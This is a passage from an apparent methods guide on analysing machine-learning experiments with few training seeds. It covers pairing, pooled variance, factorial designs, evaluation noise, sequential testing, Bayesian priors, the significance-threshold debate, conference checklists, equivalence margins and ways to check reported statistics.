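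Pairing narrows the interval only if the reduction in noise outweighs the loss of degrees of freedom, which Sharma overlooks in concluding that paired intervals are uniformly tighter whenever the correlation is positive. The loss hardly matters with 22 seeds, where the multiplier rises only from 2.02 to 2.08, but with three seeds it can cancel the whole gain. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) compares two versions of a language model over three seeds and reports that pairing cut the standard deviation by about 30%, from 2.25 to 1.55 points of perplexity, a measure of prediction error. That implies a correlation of about 0.5, yet the paired interval is slightly wider. Its half-width is 4.303 × 1.55 / √3, or 3.9 points, compared with 2.776 × 2.25 / √3, or 3.6 points, for the unpaired interval.

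### What a shared seed has to control

A shared seed can produce a useful correlation only if it controls the same things in both runs. It works best when the two methods differ only slightly and have the same architecture, initial weights and data order. If the new method adds a layer, the program may draw extra random numbers to initialise it, which changes everything drawn afterwards, including the data order. Using separate generators for the initial weights, data order and data split keeps these extra draws from changing the data order or split.

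Sharing only one source of randomness may not be enough. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter language model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Fixing the data order removed about 14% of the variance, and fixing the initial weights removed about 23%. Two runs would therefore have a correlation of roughly 0.14 if they shared only the data order, or 0.23 if they shared only the initial weights. Both are well below break-even, but these are rough estimates because each condition had only five runs.

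Even sharing the initial weights and data order between the two methods may not help much, because training amplifies small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with the same data order and random numbers after slightly altering one copy. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The same change had far less effect later in training, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. A new method usually changes training from the first step, so initial weights that happen to suit the baseline may not suit the new method. These results suggest that the two methods' scores will be only weakly correlated across shared seeds when training from scratch, but the paper did not measure that correlation, because it compared the networks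 themselves rather than their test scores.

Data splits are a better candidate for pairing, because a hard test split is hard for both methods, however differently they train. Bouthillier and colleagues found that redrawing the data caused more variation than anything else they tested, and they recommend giving both methods the same split and the same seed in every pair.

Researchers should choose between paired and unpaired designs before training, based on how strongly the scores of paired runs correlated in earlier experiments on the same task. Without such evidence, pairing is risky with three seeds but a reasonable default with five or more.

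### Pooling the noise over configurations

Most papers train more than two configurations. An ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time, might have ten configurations with three runs each. If run-to-run noise is about the same in all ten, researchers can calculate one pooled standard deviation, s_p, as for the six datasets in the previous section. Each configuration adds two degrees of freedom, for a total of 20, which gives a multiplier of 2.09.

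The interval for one configuration's average is then ± 2.09 × s_p / √3, or 1.20 s_p. If the standard deviation were estimated from that configuration's three runs alone, the multiplier would be 4.30 and the half-width 2.48 standard deviations. Pooling also reduces the half-width for the difference between two configurations from 2.27 to 1.70 standard deviations.

Pooling across many methods also nearly eliminates the increase in the multiplier that pairing causes. Williams describes a standard model in which each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the method, an effect of the seed and leftover noise. With k methods that all use the same n seeds, the leftover noise has (k − 1)(n − 1) degrees of freedom. Two methods and three seeds give 2, as in the paired t-test, but ten methods and three seeds give 18. The multiplier is then 2.10, compared with 2.09 without pairing, so pairing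 narrows the interval once the correlation exceeds about 0.01. The model assumes that a given seed shifts every method's score by the same amount.

The main risk of pooling is that the noise differs between configurations. If one configuration's true standard deviation is twice the pooled value, its nominal 95% interval will contain the true average only about 70% of the time. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained two checkpoints of one language model, saved at different stages of pretraining, 16 times each on identical responses and random rewards. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and at most 7.0, while the later one gained 4.5 on average and at most 66.5. Pooling the two would badly understate the noise in the later checkpoint.

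Three runs per configuration are too few to check from the variances alone whether the configurations are equally noisy. When ten configurations have the same true noise, the largest sample standard deviation is typically about six times the smallest, and in one experiment in twenty it is more than 23 times the smallest, so only gross violations will stand out. It helps to plot the deviations of all 30 scores from their configuration averages, which makes collapsed runs visible, and to check whether the spread grows or shrinks with the average score, as it does near 0% or 100% accuracy. Researchers should also leave out of the pool any configuration they have reason to think is unstable, such as one with a much higher learning rate. Pooling across benchmarks is rarely justified, since the standard deviations in the BERT experiments ranged from 0.2 to 6.1 points across language tasks.

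### A factorial study with two seeds per configuration

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used a pooled estimate to test five changes to a language model of about 51 million parameters. Turning each change on or off gives 32 combinations. Sengupta trained a balanced selection of 16 of these combinations with two seeds each, for 32 runs in all.

In this *factorial* design, each change is on in eight of the configurations and off in the other eight, so every comparison uses all the runs, 16 with the change and 16 without. The standard error of each comparison is σ × √(1/16 + 1/16), or 0.35σ. Testing the changes one at a time against a common baseline, with equal numbers of runs per configuration, would take 96 runs to reach the same precision, 16 for each of six configurations.

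Sengupta estimated the noise by pooling five runs of one configuration, which gave four degrees of freedom, with two runs of each of the other 15, which gave one each. The pooled standard deviation of the prediction loss was 0.0036 nats, with 19 degrees of freedom. For a single 95% interval, the standard error is multiplied by 2.09 with the pooled estimate, compared with 12.7 with an estimate from just one configuration's two runs. The standard error of each comparison was 0.0013 nats, and the 95% margin, widened to allow for 15 comparisons, was ±0.0043 nats.

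| Change | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each word | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| Muon, a different optimiser | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| A cheaper memory mechanism in place of most attention layers | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| A gate on the attention output | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |

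Lower loss is better, so the first four changes help. With only one seed, Sengupta had estimated the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, assuming most were close to zero. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats, nearly six times too large, so only the first three changes stood out from the noise. With the second seed, Sengupta could also establish that extra normalisation helps and detect six small interactions, where one change alters how well another works.

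The design measures the average effect of each change across the selected combinations, whereas a simple comparison with a baseline measures the effect of adding that change alone. Adding the gate alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats in one seed, but its average effect across the selected combinations was close to zero. Because half of the combinations were not run, the measured effect of each change also includes any joint effect of the other four, and more seeds cannot separate the two.

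Sengupta warns that the noise may differ between configurations, and that errors may be correlated between runs with the same seed because those runs saw identical batches of data. A shift common to all configurations would cancel out of every comparison but inflate the noise estimate. The differences between the two seeds across the 15 published comparisons, which are unaffected by any common shift, imply a standard deviation of about 0.0038 nats. This gives no sign of a large common shift, but two seeds are too few to rule out subtler dependence.

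### Measuring each trained model more precisely

Part of the spread between runs comes from the evaluation rather than the training. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated the two for agents that search for an object in a small grid world. With n seeds, m test maps and k evaluations per map, the variance of a method's average score on a fixed set of maps is

σ²_seed / n + σ²_seed×map / (nm) + σ²_noise / (nmk).

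The first term comes from training, the second from different seeds doing well on different maps, and the third from chance during evaluation. More maps shrink the last two terms and more evaluations shrink the third, but only more seeds shrink the first.

If training and evaluation contribute equally to the variance of a run's score, an unlimited test set would halve that variance and narrow the confidence interval by 29%. Going from three paired seeds to four narrows it by 33% on average. An unlimited test set would narrow the interval more than a fourth seed only if evaluation accounts for more than about 56% of the variance.

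The share of variance that comes from evaluation noise depends on the metric. Reveron-Fonseca trained two types of agent with 30 seeds each and re-evaluated every saved model three times. Detecting a 10-point gap in the final success rate takes about ten paired seeds. Another common metric is whether the agent "acquired" the task, meaning that it scored above a threshold twice in a row. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this yes-or-no verdict, because a little luck can flip it when scores are near the threshold. Detecting a gap of the same size with this metric would take about a hundred seeds.

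*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), which studies how the choice and order of training data affect a model, also found that evaluation caused most of the noise within one protocol, and describes this part as the one that takes less compute to reduce. Even with unlimited evaluation, its three measures would still have training noise of 0.004 to 0.012. For the Greek reasoning model, by contrast, Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error from their 1,000 test items, which they put at ±3.4 points.

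*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calculates how large a difference between two language models must be to reach p < 0.05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The threshold is about 11 points if each model answers each problem once and the analysis ignores that both models faced the same problems. Either comparing the models problem by problem or averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. These thresholds are for two particular trained models, so they do not include training noise.

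A run's scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, and averaging the scores of the last few reduces this noise with extra evaluation but no extra training. *Signal and Noise* observed a range of 1.7 points on one benchmark over the last 30 checkpoints of a single run. It tested averaging by using small models trained on 25 different text collections to predict which collections would work better for a larger model. Averaging raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% for the combined score on 30 tasks, though most single tasks changed by about a point or less. In a comparison of two training runs on software-repair tasks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio of the difference to its standard error from 1.7 to 3.5. Five checkpoints from each of three runs still count as three observations, because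 the checkpoints of a run share its initial weights and most of its training.

**Smoother metrics.** Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. Bits per byte, the measure from the Nepali comparison, reflects small changes in the probability a model gives to the right answer. *Signal and Noise* compared the two kinds of metric by their signal-to-noise ratio, the spread of scores between models divided by the fluctuation between checkpoints. It also measured how often a 150-million-parameter model ranked two text collections in the same order as a billion-parameter model.

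| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct rankings, usual metric | Correct rankings, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH, mathematics | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP, programming | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

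Measuring bits per byte instead of accuracy helps most where small models get almost every answer wrong and accuracy barely moves. However, the claim is then about bits per byte, and a method can raise the probability of right answers without making the model produce more of them.

A well-chosen subset of test items can compare models more reliably than the full test. *Signal and Noise* ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 had a higher ratio than the full test and raised the share of correct rankings by 2.6 points. Researchers need to select the subjects using earlier models, because selecting them on the models under comparison would favour whichever method did well on them by chance.

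### Why more items cannot replace more runs

Any two models differ slightly, even when they were trained with the same method, so a test with enough items will find a difference.

Suppose a researcher trains two equally good methods once each and tests the difference at the 5% level, accounting only for the uncertainty from the test items. If the standard error of the difference due to the items equals the standard deviation between training runs of the same method, the test gives a false positive 26% of the time. The rate rises to 51% with four times as many items and to 73% with sixteen times as many.

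*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, differences within pairs were statistically significant more often than the item-based test should allow. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, they were significant less often than expected. Training noise can therefore be larger or smaller than item noise, and finding out which requires repeated training.

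### Adding seeds after a look at the results

Researchers often run three seeds, find a promising but non-significant gain, and then run three more. This saves computing when the first three are decisive, but the second test adds another chance of a false positive. If the methods do not differ and the paired differences are normal, a t-test after three seeds gives a false positive 5% of the time. Testing all six seeds whenever the first result is not significant raises the total to about 9%. Each further test raises it again, and a researcher who keeps adding seeds until p falls below 0.05 will eventually get a significant result even if the methods do not differ.

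Fixing the testing rule in advance can keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%. The simplest rule is to choose the final number of seeds and run no test before reaching it. Another is to split the 5% between two tests, for example by using a threshold of 0.01 after three seeds and 0.04 after six. The first test then requires t above 9.92, which only a very strong result will reach. The second requires t above 2.76, only slightly more than the 2.57 needed without the early test.

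A third kind of rule adds seeds when the interval is too wide, whatever the size of the gain. With normal noise, the average difference is independent of the sample standard deviation, so this rule does not bias the estimated gain. But it makes the ordinary interval slightly too narrow, because the experiment tends to stop when the sample standard deviation happens to be small. An interval that keeps the standard deviation and multiplier from the first stage, but divides by the square root of the final number of seeds, has exact coverage. This works better with a first stage of eight seeds than with three, because the multiplier stays at 2.36 instead of 4.30.

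*ERRAND* (2026), a study of how AI agents maintain their memory, registered its seed counts before the experiment: three for baselines, five for most of the main comparisons, and eight for one important pair, which could be extended to eleven for greater precision. In the grid-world study, Reveron-Fonseca listed all the seeds in a plan before training. After looking at 46 of 80 runs in the second part, he added another type of agent and labelled its results exploratory, so readers can apply a stricter standard to them than to the planned comparisons.

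### Using what earlier runs showed about the noise

Three new runs say little about the noise, but a laboratory may have trained similar models on the same task many times. A Bayesian analysis can include that information without assuming anything about whether the new method is better. The version that Williams describes starts with no information about the noise or the difference, and its 95% interval is the same as the ordinary t interval. With an informative prior for the noise, the estimated variance becomes a weighted average:

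s²_combined = (ν₀s₀² + νs²) / (ν₀ + ν).

Here s₀ is the standard deviation from earlier runs, ν₀ is its degrees of freedom, and s and ν are the corresponding values from the new runs. The multiplier comes from the t distribution with ν₀ + ν degrees of freedom. If the earlier runs are given full weight, this calculation is the same as pooling.

The preference-optimisation pilot used three seeds and had a mean difference of 0.023 with a standard deviation of 0.0185. The table shows how its interval would change with different invented priors.

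| Earlier standard deviation | Degrees of freedom given to it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.023 to 0.069 |
| 0.020 | 4 | −0.004 to 0.051 |
| 0.020 | 10 | −0.002 to 0.048 |
| 0.010 | 10 | 0.008 to 0.038 |

Even a prior with four degrees of freedom cuts the interval's width by 40%. If the earlier runs used a slightly different model or dataset, researchers can use a lower ν₀ than those runs would strictly give, and the second row shows that they lose little by doing so. The earlier estimate, s₀, must also be for the same quantity as the new analysis, so an analysis of paired differences needs an s₀ calculated from paired differences.

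In the last row, halving the earlier standard deviation moves the interval above zero, so the conclusion depends on a number that the new experiment did not measure. Comparing the new and earlier standard deviations is a weak safeguard against an earlier value that is too low. With ten earlier degrees of freedom, the standard deviation of three new differences has to be about twice the earlier one before the mismatch is significant at the 0.05 level, so the pilot's 0.0185 would pass against an earlier value of 0.010. Researchers should choose the earlier runs before seeing the new results, and report the ordinary t interval next to the Bayesian one.

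## Writing the result, judging one, and whether to keep the p-value

A paper with three or four seeds should lead with the raw difference and its t interval. It can also give a p-value, as long as it states the lowest p-value the test could have returned. Statisticians disagree about whether to drop significance thresholds, or even p-values.

### The dispute over thresholds

In a 2016 statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association warned that treating p ≤ 0.05 as a licence for scientific claims "leads to considerable distortion of the scientific process". *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reviews the decade that followed. In 2018 one group proposed lowering the threshold to 0.005, and Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers should justify a threshold for each study. In 2019 *The American Statistician* published a special issue of 43 papers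 on the subject, which was not an official statement of the association. That year, several statisticians also called for retiring statistical significance. In 2021 a task force set up by the association's president defended p-values and significance tests as valid when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, would keep p-values but drop the significance threshold. They treat p as a graded measure of evidence, so 0.04 and 0.06 mean almost the same thing. They also argue that significance often fails to repeat even when an effect is real. If two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, exactly one will be significant 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and readers may wrongly conclude that the effect failed to replicate. A paired t-test with three seeds has 47% power to detect a difference of two standard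 deviations, so two laboratories running that comparison would disagree about significance roughly half the time.

The main argument for keeping a threshold is that it limits false claims. If the test's assumptions hold and researchers follow a fixed plan, those who claim a difference only when p < 0.05 will do so in at most 5% of the comparisons where the methods do not differ. Treating the p-value as a graded measure of evidence sets no such limit, because it gives no rule for when to claim a difference. The limit matters most when someone must act on many results, as when an AI agent tests its own proposed changes and keeps those that pass.

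The analysis plan matters as much as the p-value threshold. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, researchers who checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p < 0.05 got false positives in 37.6% of studies. Replacing p-values with confidence intervals would not solve this. As Patra and Jha point out, a 95% interval loses its stated coverage if researchers select it from many because it excludes zero.

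*Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned significance tests and other inferential statistics in 2015. *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* (2019) examined the 31 articles the journal published in 2016. It found multiple cases where authors claimed more than their data would have supported if they had considered statistical significance. Readers could seldom notice, because the articles left out the information needed to check.

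This is limited evidence for thresholds. The articles all come from a single year after the ban, so they cannot show whether overstatement became more common, and the study judged overstatement by statistical significance. The ban also covered inferential statistics in general, including confidence intervals, so the result is a better argument against publishing averages alone than against replacing p-values with intervals.

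*Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024) studies how well a significant difference between two classifiers predicts the result of a repeat experiment. Its formulas cover comparisons over several datasets and comparisons by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts. Berrar found that a p-value just below 0.05 predicted that result barely better than a coin flip. For a replication probability of about 0.95, he recommends a significance threshold of 0.003 or lower.

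With three seeds, a paired t-test that just reaches p = 0.05 has a d_z of 2.48, or 1.40 after the small-sample correction. If 1.40 were the true value, a repeat with three new seeds would be significant only 29% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.003 would not help much with so few seeds, because t would have to exceed 18. An exact paired test would need at least ten seeds, all favouring the same method, to reach that threshold.

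The dispute therefore matters less in practice for three seeds than for larger experiments. The exact paired test can never reach a threshold of 0.05, and its p-value can take only four values, so it is a poor graded measure too. The t-test can serve either purpose only if researchers have reason to believe the differences are roughly normal. Both sides could accept a report that gives the estimate, the interval and the individual scores.

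### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors in its paper checklist whether they report suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors may answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should explain which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of computing required.

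NeurIPS prefers that authors report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than claim a 96% confidence interval if they have not verified that the errors are normal. This part of the guidance is misleading for three runs, because the 96% would be wrong even if the errors were normal. The mean plus or minus two standard errors would then contain the true value 82% of the time, and the mean plus or minus two standard deviations would contain it 93% of the time.

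In the checklist for its 2026 artificial intelligence conference, AAAI (2025) asks authors for the number of runs behind each result and a measure of variation. It also asks whether they judged improvements with appropriate tests, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With fewer than six seeds or datasets, that test cannot give a significant two-sided result at the 5% level.

ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* for language-processing papers asks for error bars or summary statistics but not for a significance test. Authors must make clear whether a number is from one run, the best of several or an average. The checklist also suggests Clopper–Pearson intervals, which authors can calculate from the number of correct answers. These intervals account for the uncertainty from the choice of test items but not for the variation between training runs. None of the three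 checklists sets a minimum number of runs.

Some researchers doubt that such rules help. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) calls statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval". He sees why regulators require tests for medicines, but says no one has explained why machine-learning papers need rules about error bars. A response in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), on a statistics blog, agrees that statistics can create a false appearance of rigour, but asks what the alternative is, since without such rules readers may not know what an error bar represents.

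With three runs, an error bar of one standard error is less than a quarter as long as the 95% t interval from the same scores. An unlabelled bar can therefore make weak evidence look strong, whatever one thinks of significance tests.

### An order for reporting

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends putting the size of the effect first and the test result last. The following order adapts that advice to three or four seeds:

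1. The score of every run, with its seed, including runs that failed.
2. The raw difference in the metric's own units, with its 95% t interval.
3. The number of runs per method, what varied between them, and whether the analysis paired them.
4. The number of seeds on which the new method did better.
5. A corrected effect size and its divisor, if readers need to compare different metrics.
6. The exact p-value and the lowest value possible with that number of runs.

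The individual scores fit on one line, and readers can calculate everything else from them. The tutorial generally favours bootstrap intervals, but for fewer than eight runs it prefers the t interval if the normality assumption is reasonable. It also treats ten seeds as a practical minimum. A paper with three seeds should state this limitation, and NeurIPS instructs its reviewers not to penalise authors for doing so.

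A paper can also use different experiments for different purposes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) studies how language-model training changes when researchers rewrite the model's parameters in an equivalent form. Its main comparisons use seven paired seeds and exact p-values. It uses larger models, with three seeds each, to check whether the findings hold at other sizes. For one comparison, it reports the observed differences without a p-value or Cohen's d, which is sensible when a test would add little.

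### Two results, overstated and reworded

An overstated account of the preference-optimisation pilot might read:

> Training on high-disagreement prompts improves response quality (+0.023, 95% CI 0.002 to 0.035), with a very large effect (d = 1.26) that is consistent across seeds.

The arithmetic is correct, but the wording is not justified. The interval is a percentile bootstrap, which has 75% coverage here, and the effect size is uncorrected. "Consistent" describes gains of 0.035 and 0.002, which differ by a factor of more than 17. A better version would be:

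> In a pilot with three paired seeds, the model trained on high-disagreement prompts scored 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 higher than the model trained on random prompts. One separate judge scored both models on 120 new prompts. The mean difference was 0.023 (95% t interval −0.023 to 0.069). All three differences were positive, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.25, the lowest possible with three pairs. The results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain three times the observed one, so they establish neither an improvement nor equivalence.

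For the six-dataset example, an overstated version might read:

> Our method significantly outperforms the baseline on all six datasets (p < 0.001), demonstrating that it generalises.

The p-value comes from treating 18 paired differences as if they were 18 datasets. The sentence also suggests six significant results, when no dataset has a significant result of its own. The data support this instead:

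> On six datasets with three paired seeds each, the new method scored 0.93 points higher on average. The 95% interval for new training runs on these datasets is 0.38 to 1.49 points. The mean gain per dataset ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 points. An exact sign-flip test on the six means gives p = 0.031, the lowest two-sided value possible with six datasets. Each dataset's own interval includes zero, so we cannot tell which datasets benefit. If these datasets represent a wider set, the interval for the average gain across that set is 0.53 to 1.34 points, but six datasets are too few to check the assumptions behind it.

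The reworded versions use the past tense for what happened in these runs. "Outperforms" is a prediction about future runs, so it needs an interval or a test to support it. The scope belongs in the same sentence as the claim, because readers often quote the result without the limitations section.

### Claiming that there is no important difference

Researchers sometimes want to show that a method works about as well as one that needs more resources. A non-significant p-value cannot show this. To do so, they should first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They can claim equivalence if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

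*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives the example of a scheduling program that uses 40% less computing than its rival. The equivalence margin is 2% of average delay, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1% to +1.4%. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the researchers can claim equivalence. To show only that the new method is not much worse, they need an interval that excludes losses larger than the margin, and it can extend any distance in the other direction.

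The margin should be based on the consequences of being wrong. In Patra and Jha's example, a school district considering a reading app decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and teaching time. In machine learning, a margin in the metric's own units is usually better, because a margin in standard deviations across seeds would be wider for noisier methods.

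Three seeds rarely give an interval narrow enough to support equivalence. The table shows how small the standard deviation of the paired differences must be to support it within one percentage point, even when the observed mean difference is zero.

| Paired seeds | Largest standard deviation, 95% interval | Largest standard deviation, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 points | 0.59 points |
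| 4 | 0.63 points | 0.85 points |
| 5 | 0.81 points | 1.05 points |
| 6 | 0.95 points | 1.22 points |
| 10 | 1.40 points | 1.73 points |

The 90% column corresponds to the usual equivalence test, which combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Using the 90% interval leads to a false conclusion of equivalence at most 5% of the time, and using the 95% interval at most 2.5%. Either interval is acceptable if the researchers choose it in advance.

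If two methods are truly equal and their paired differences have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval from three seeds will fit inside a one-point margin in only about 6% of experiments. Most three-seed papers therefore have to report that the comparison is inconclusive.

In the six-dataset example, the interval of 0.38 to 1.49 excludes zero but lies inside a margin of two points, so the gain would be statistically significant but too small to matter. With a margin of one point, the gain would still be significant, but it would be unclear whether it is large enough to matter. Researchers who chose the margin after seeing the interval could pick the conclusion they preferred.

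### A rule of two standard deviations

Some papers use their own rule instead of a significance test. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, train neural networks to compress the outlines of inkjet droplets into a few numbers. They train every model with three seeds and call a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation.

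The rule amounts to requiring a Cohen's d above 2. With n runs per method, Student's t equals d × √(n/2), so for three runs the threshold is t = 2.45, which gives p = 0.07. The next table shows how this changes with more runs.

| Runs per method | p-value at the rule's threshold | Cohen's d needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.94 |

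The two-standard-deviation rule is slightly more lenient than the usual test with three runs and stricter with four or more. Its main flaw is that the threshold does not fall as the number of runs grows. If the true difference is one standard deviation, adding runs makes the rule less likely to detect it, because the estimate settles near one standard deviation, below the threshold of two. A threshold based on t avoids this problem.

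With three runs, the rule is still much better than comparing averages by eye. Hashemi and colleagues also apply it to their own preferred results, and they report that several differences that looked decisive with one seed became null results under it. The largest effect passes easily, at 13 pooled standard deviations. It came from adding a term to the training objective, which raised the score for how well groupings in the compressed space matched groupings of the original shapes from 0.06 to 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

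When a difference fails the rule but is in the same direction throughout, Hashemi and colleagues call it a trend and print the ratio so that readers can judge it. For example, one method for filling in missing video frames had the lowest error in all nine comparisons with its closest rivals, though no single difference passed the rule. They report the consistent order but decline to name a best method. They are right to be cautious, especially because the nine comparisons reuse the same trained models and so aren't independent.

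They are less careful when they suggest that a failed comparison with three seeds shows there is no large effect. If the observed difference is just under two pooled standard deviations, the 95% interval extends to about 4.3. Even an observed difference of zero rules out only true differences above 2.3 pooled standard deviations, which is far beyond what would count as large in most papers.

### Checks on a published table

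A reviewer can check many reported results with a calculator. Small mismatches often come from rounding. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* notes that subtracting two rounded averages can give a slightly different result from averaging the unrounded differences.

A reader can check a two-sided p-value from an exact paired test with n pairs by multiplying it by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which should give a whole number. With three seeds the multiplier is 4, so 0.25 and 0.50 are possible and 0.04 is not. For an unpaired test with three runs per method and no ties, the multiplier is 10. A value that fails this check may come from a t-test, a normal approximation or random sampling of the rearrangements, and the authors should say which.

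Readers can also use the p-value to check which n the test used. Suppose a paper reports a mean paired gain of 1.2 points, a standard deviation of 1.0 and three seeds, with p = 0.001. Three pairs would give t = 1.2 × √3 / 1.0 = 2.08 and p = 0.17. With the same mean and standard deviation, p = 0.001 would require about 13 pairs, so the analysis probably treated test items, checkpoints or repeated evaluations as separate runs.

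A reader can check a reported Cohen's d by dividing the difference between the averages by √((s₁² + s₀²)/2), the pooled standard deviation for equal numbers of runs. With three runs per group, a printed d that is 1.22 times the recalculated value suggests that the standard deviations were computed by dividing by n instead of n − 1. A ratio of 1.73 probably comes from using standard errors instead of standard deviations, and a ratio of 0.71 may come from forgetting to halve the sum of the variances. This check doesn't work for d_z, which requires the individual paired scores.

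The droplet study, for example, compares models that compress each shape to two numbers with models that use five, and reports interpolation errors of 0.120 ± 0.001 and 0.136 ± 0.010. It gives the difference as 1.6 pooled standard deviations, below its threshold of 2. The usual formula, which divides the sum of the two variances by two before taking the square root, gives 2.25. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, but leaving out the division by two gives 1.6. Two other rows of the same table match the usual formula, so the paper seems to have used different divisors in different rows.

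With the usual divisor, the difference would count as significant under the paper's own rule. Student's t-test gives p = 0.05 and Welch's about 0.11, so the evidence is weak with either test. Hashemi and colleagues' main conclusion, that two numbers are enough, still holds because the two-number models had the lower error.

Readers can often identify an unlabelled interval by dividing half its width by the standard deviation of the runs or paired differences it summarises. With three values, this ratio is 2.48 for a 95% t interval, 1.13 for an interval of ±1.96 standard errors, and 0.58 for a bar of one standard error. For a percentile bootstrap interval, the ratio is between 0.87 and 1.00, and the ends are the lowest and highest values. The ratio is exactly 1 for a bar of one standard deviation, so readers may need the individual scores to distinguish it from a bootstrap interval.

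Missing runs are harder to detect. Gaps in a list of seed numbers, or rows with different numbers of runs, are reasons to ask whether runs were left out. On a small test set, the average can also help show whether the reported number of runs is right. With 100 test items and three runs, the average accuracy must be a whole number of correct answers out of 300, so it could be 76.33% or 76.67% but not 76.50%. An average of 76.50% is possible with two runs or four. This check works only if the average is reported to enough decimal places and the metric counts correct answers.

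If researchers train a method four times and discard the worst result, they raise its mean score by 0.34 standard deviations on average and make the results look less noisy than they are. Reviewers should therefore ask how many runs the researchers started and, for each run missing from the table, what it scored and why it was excluded.
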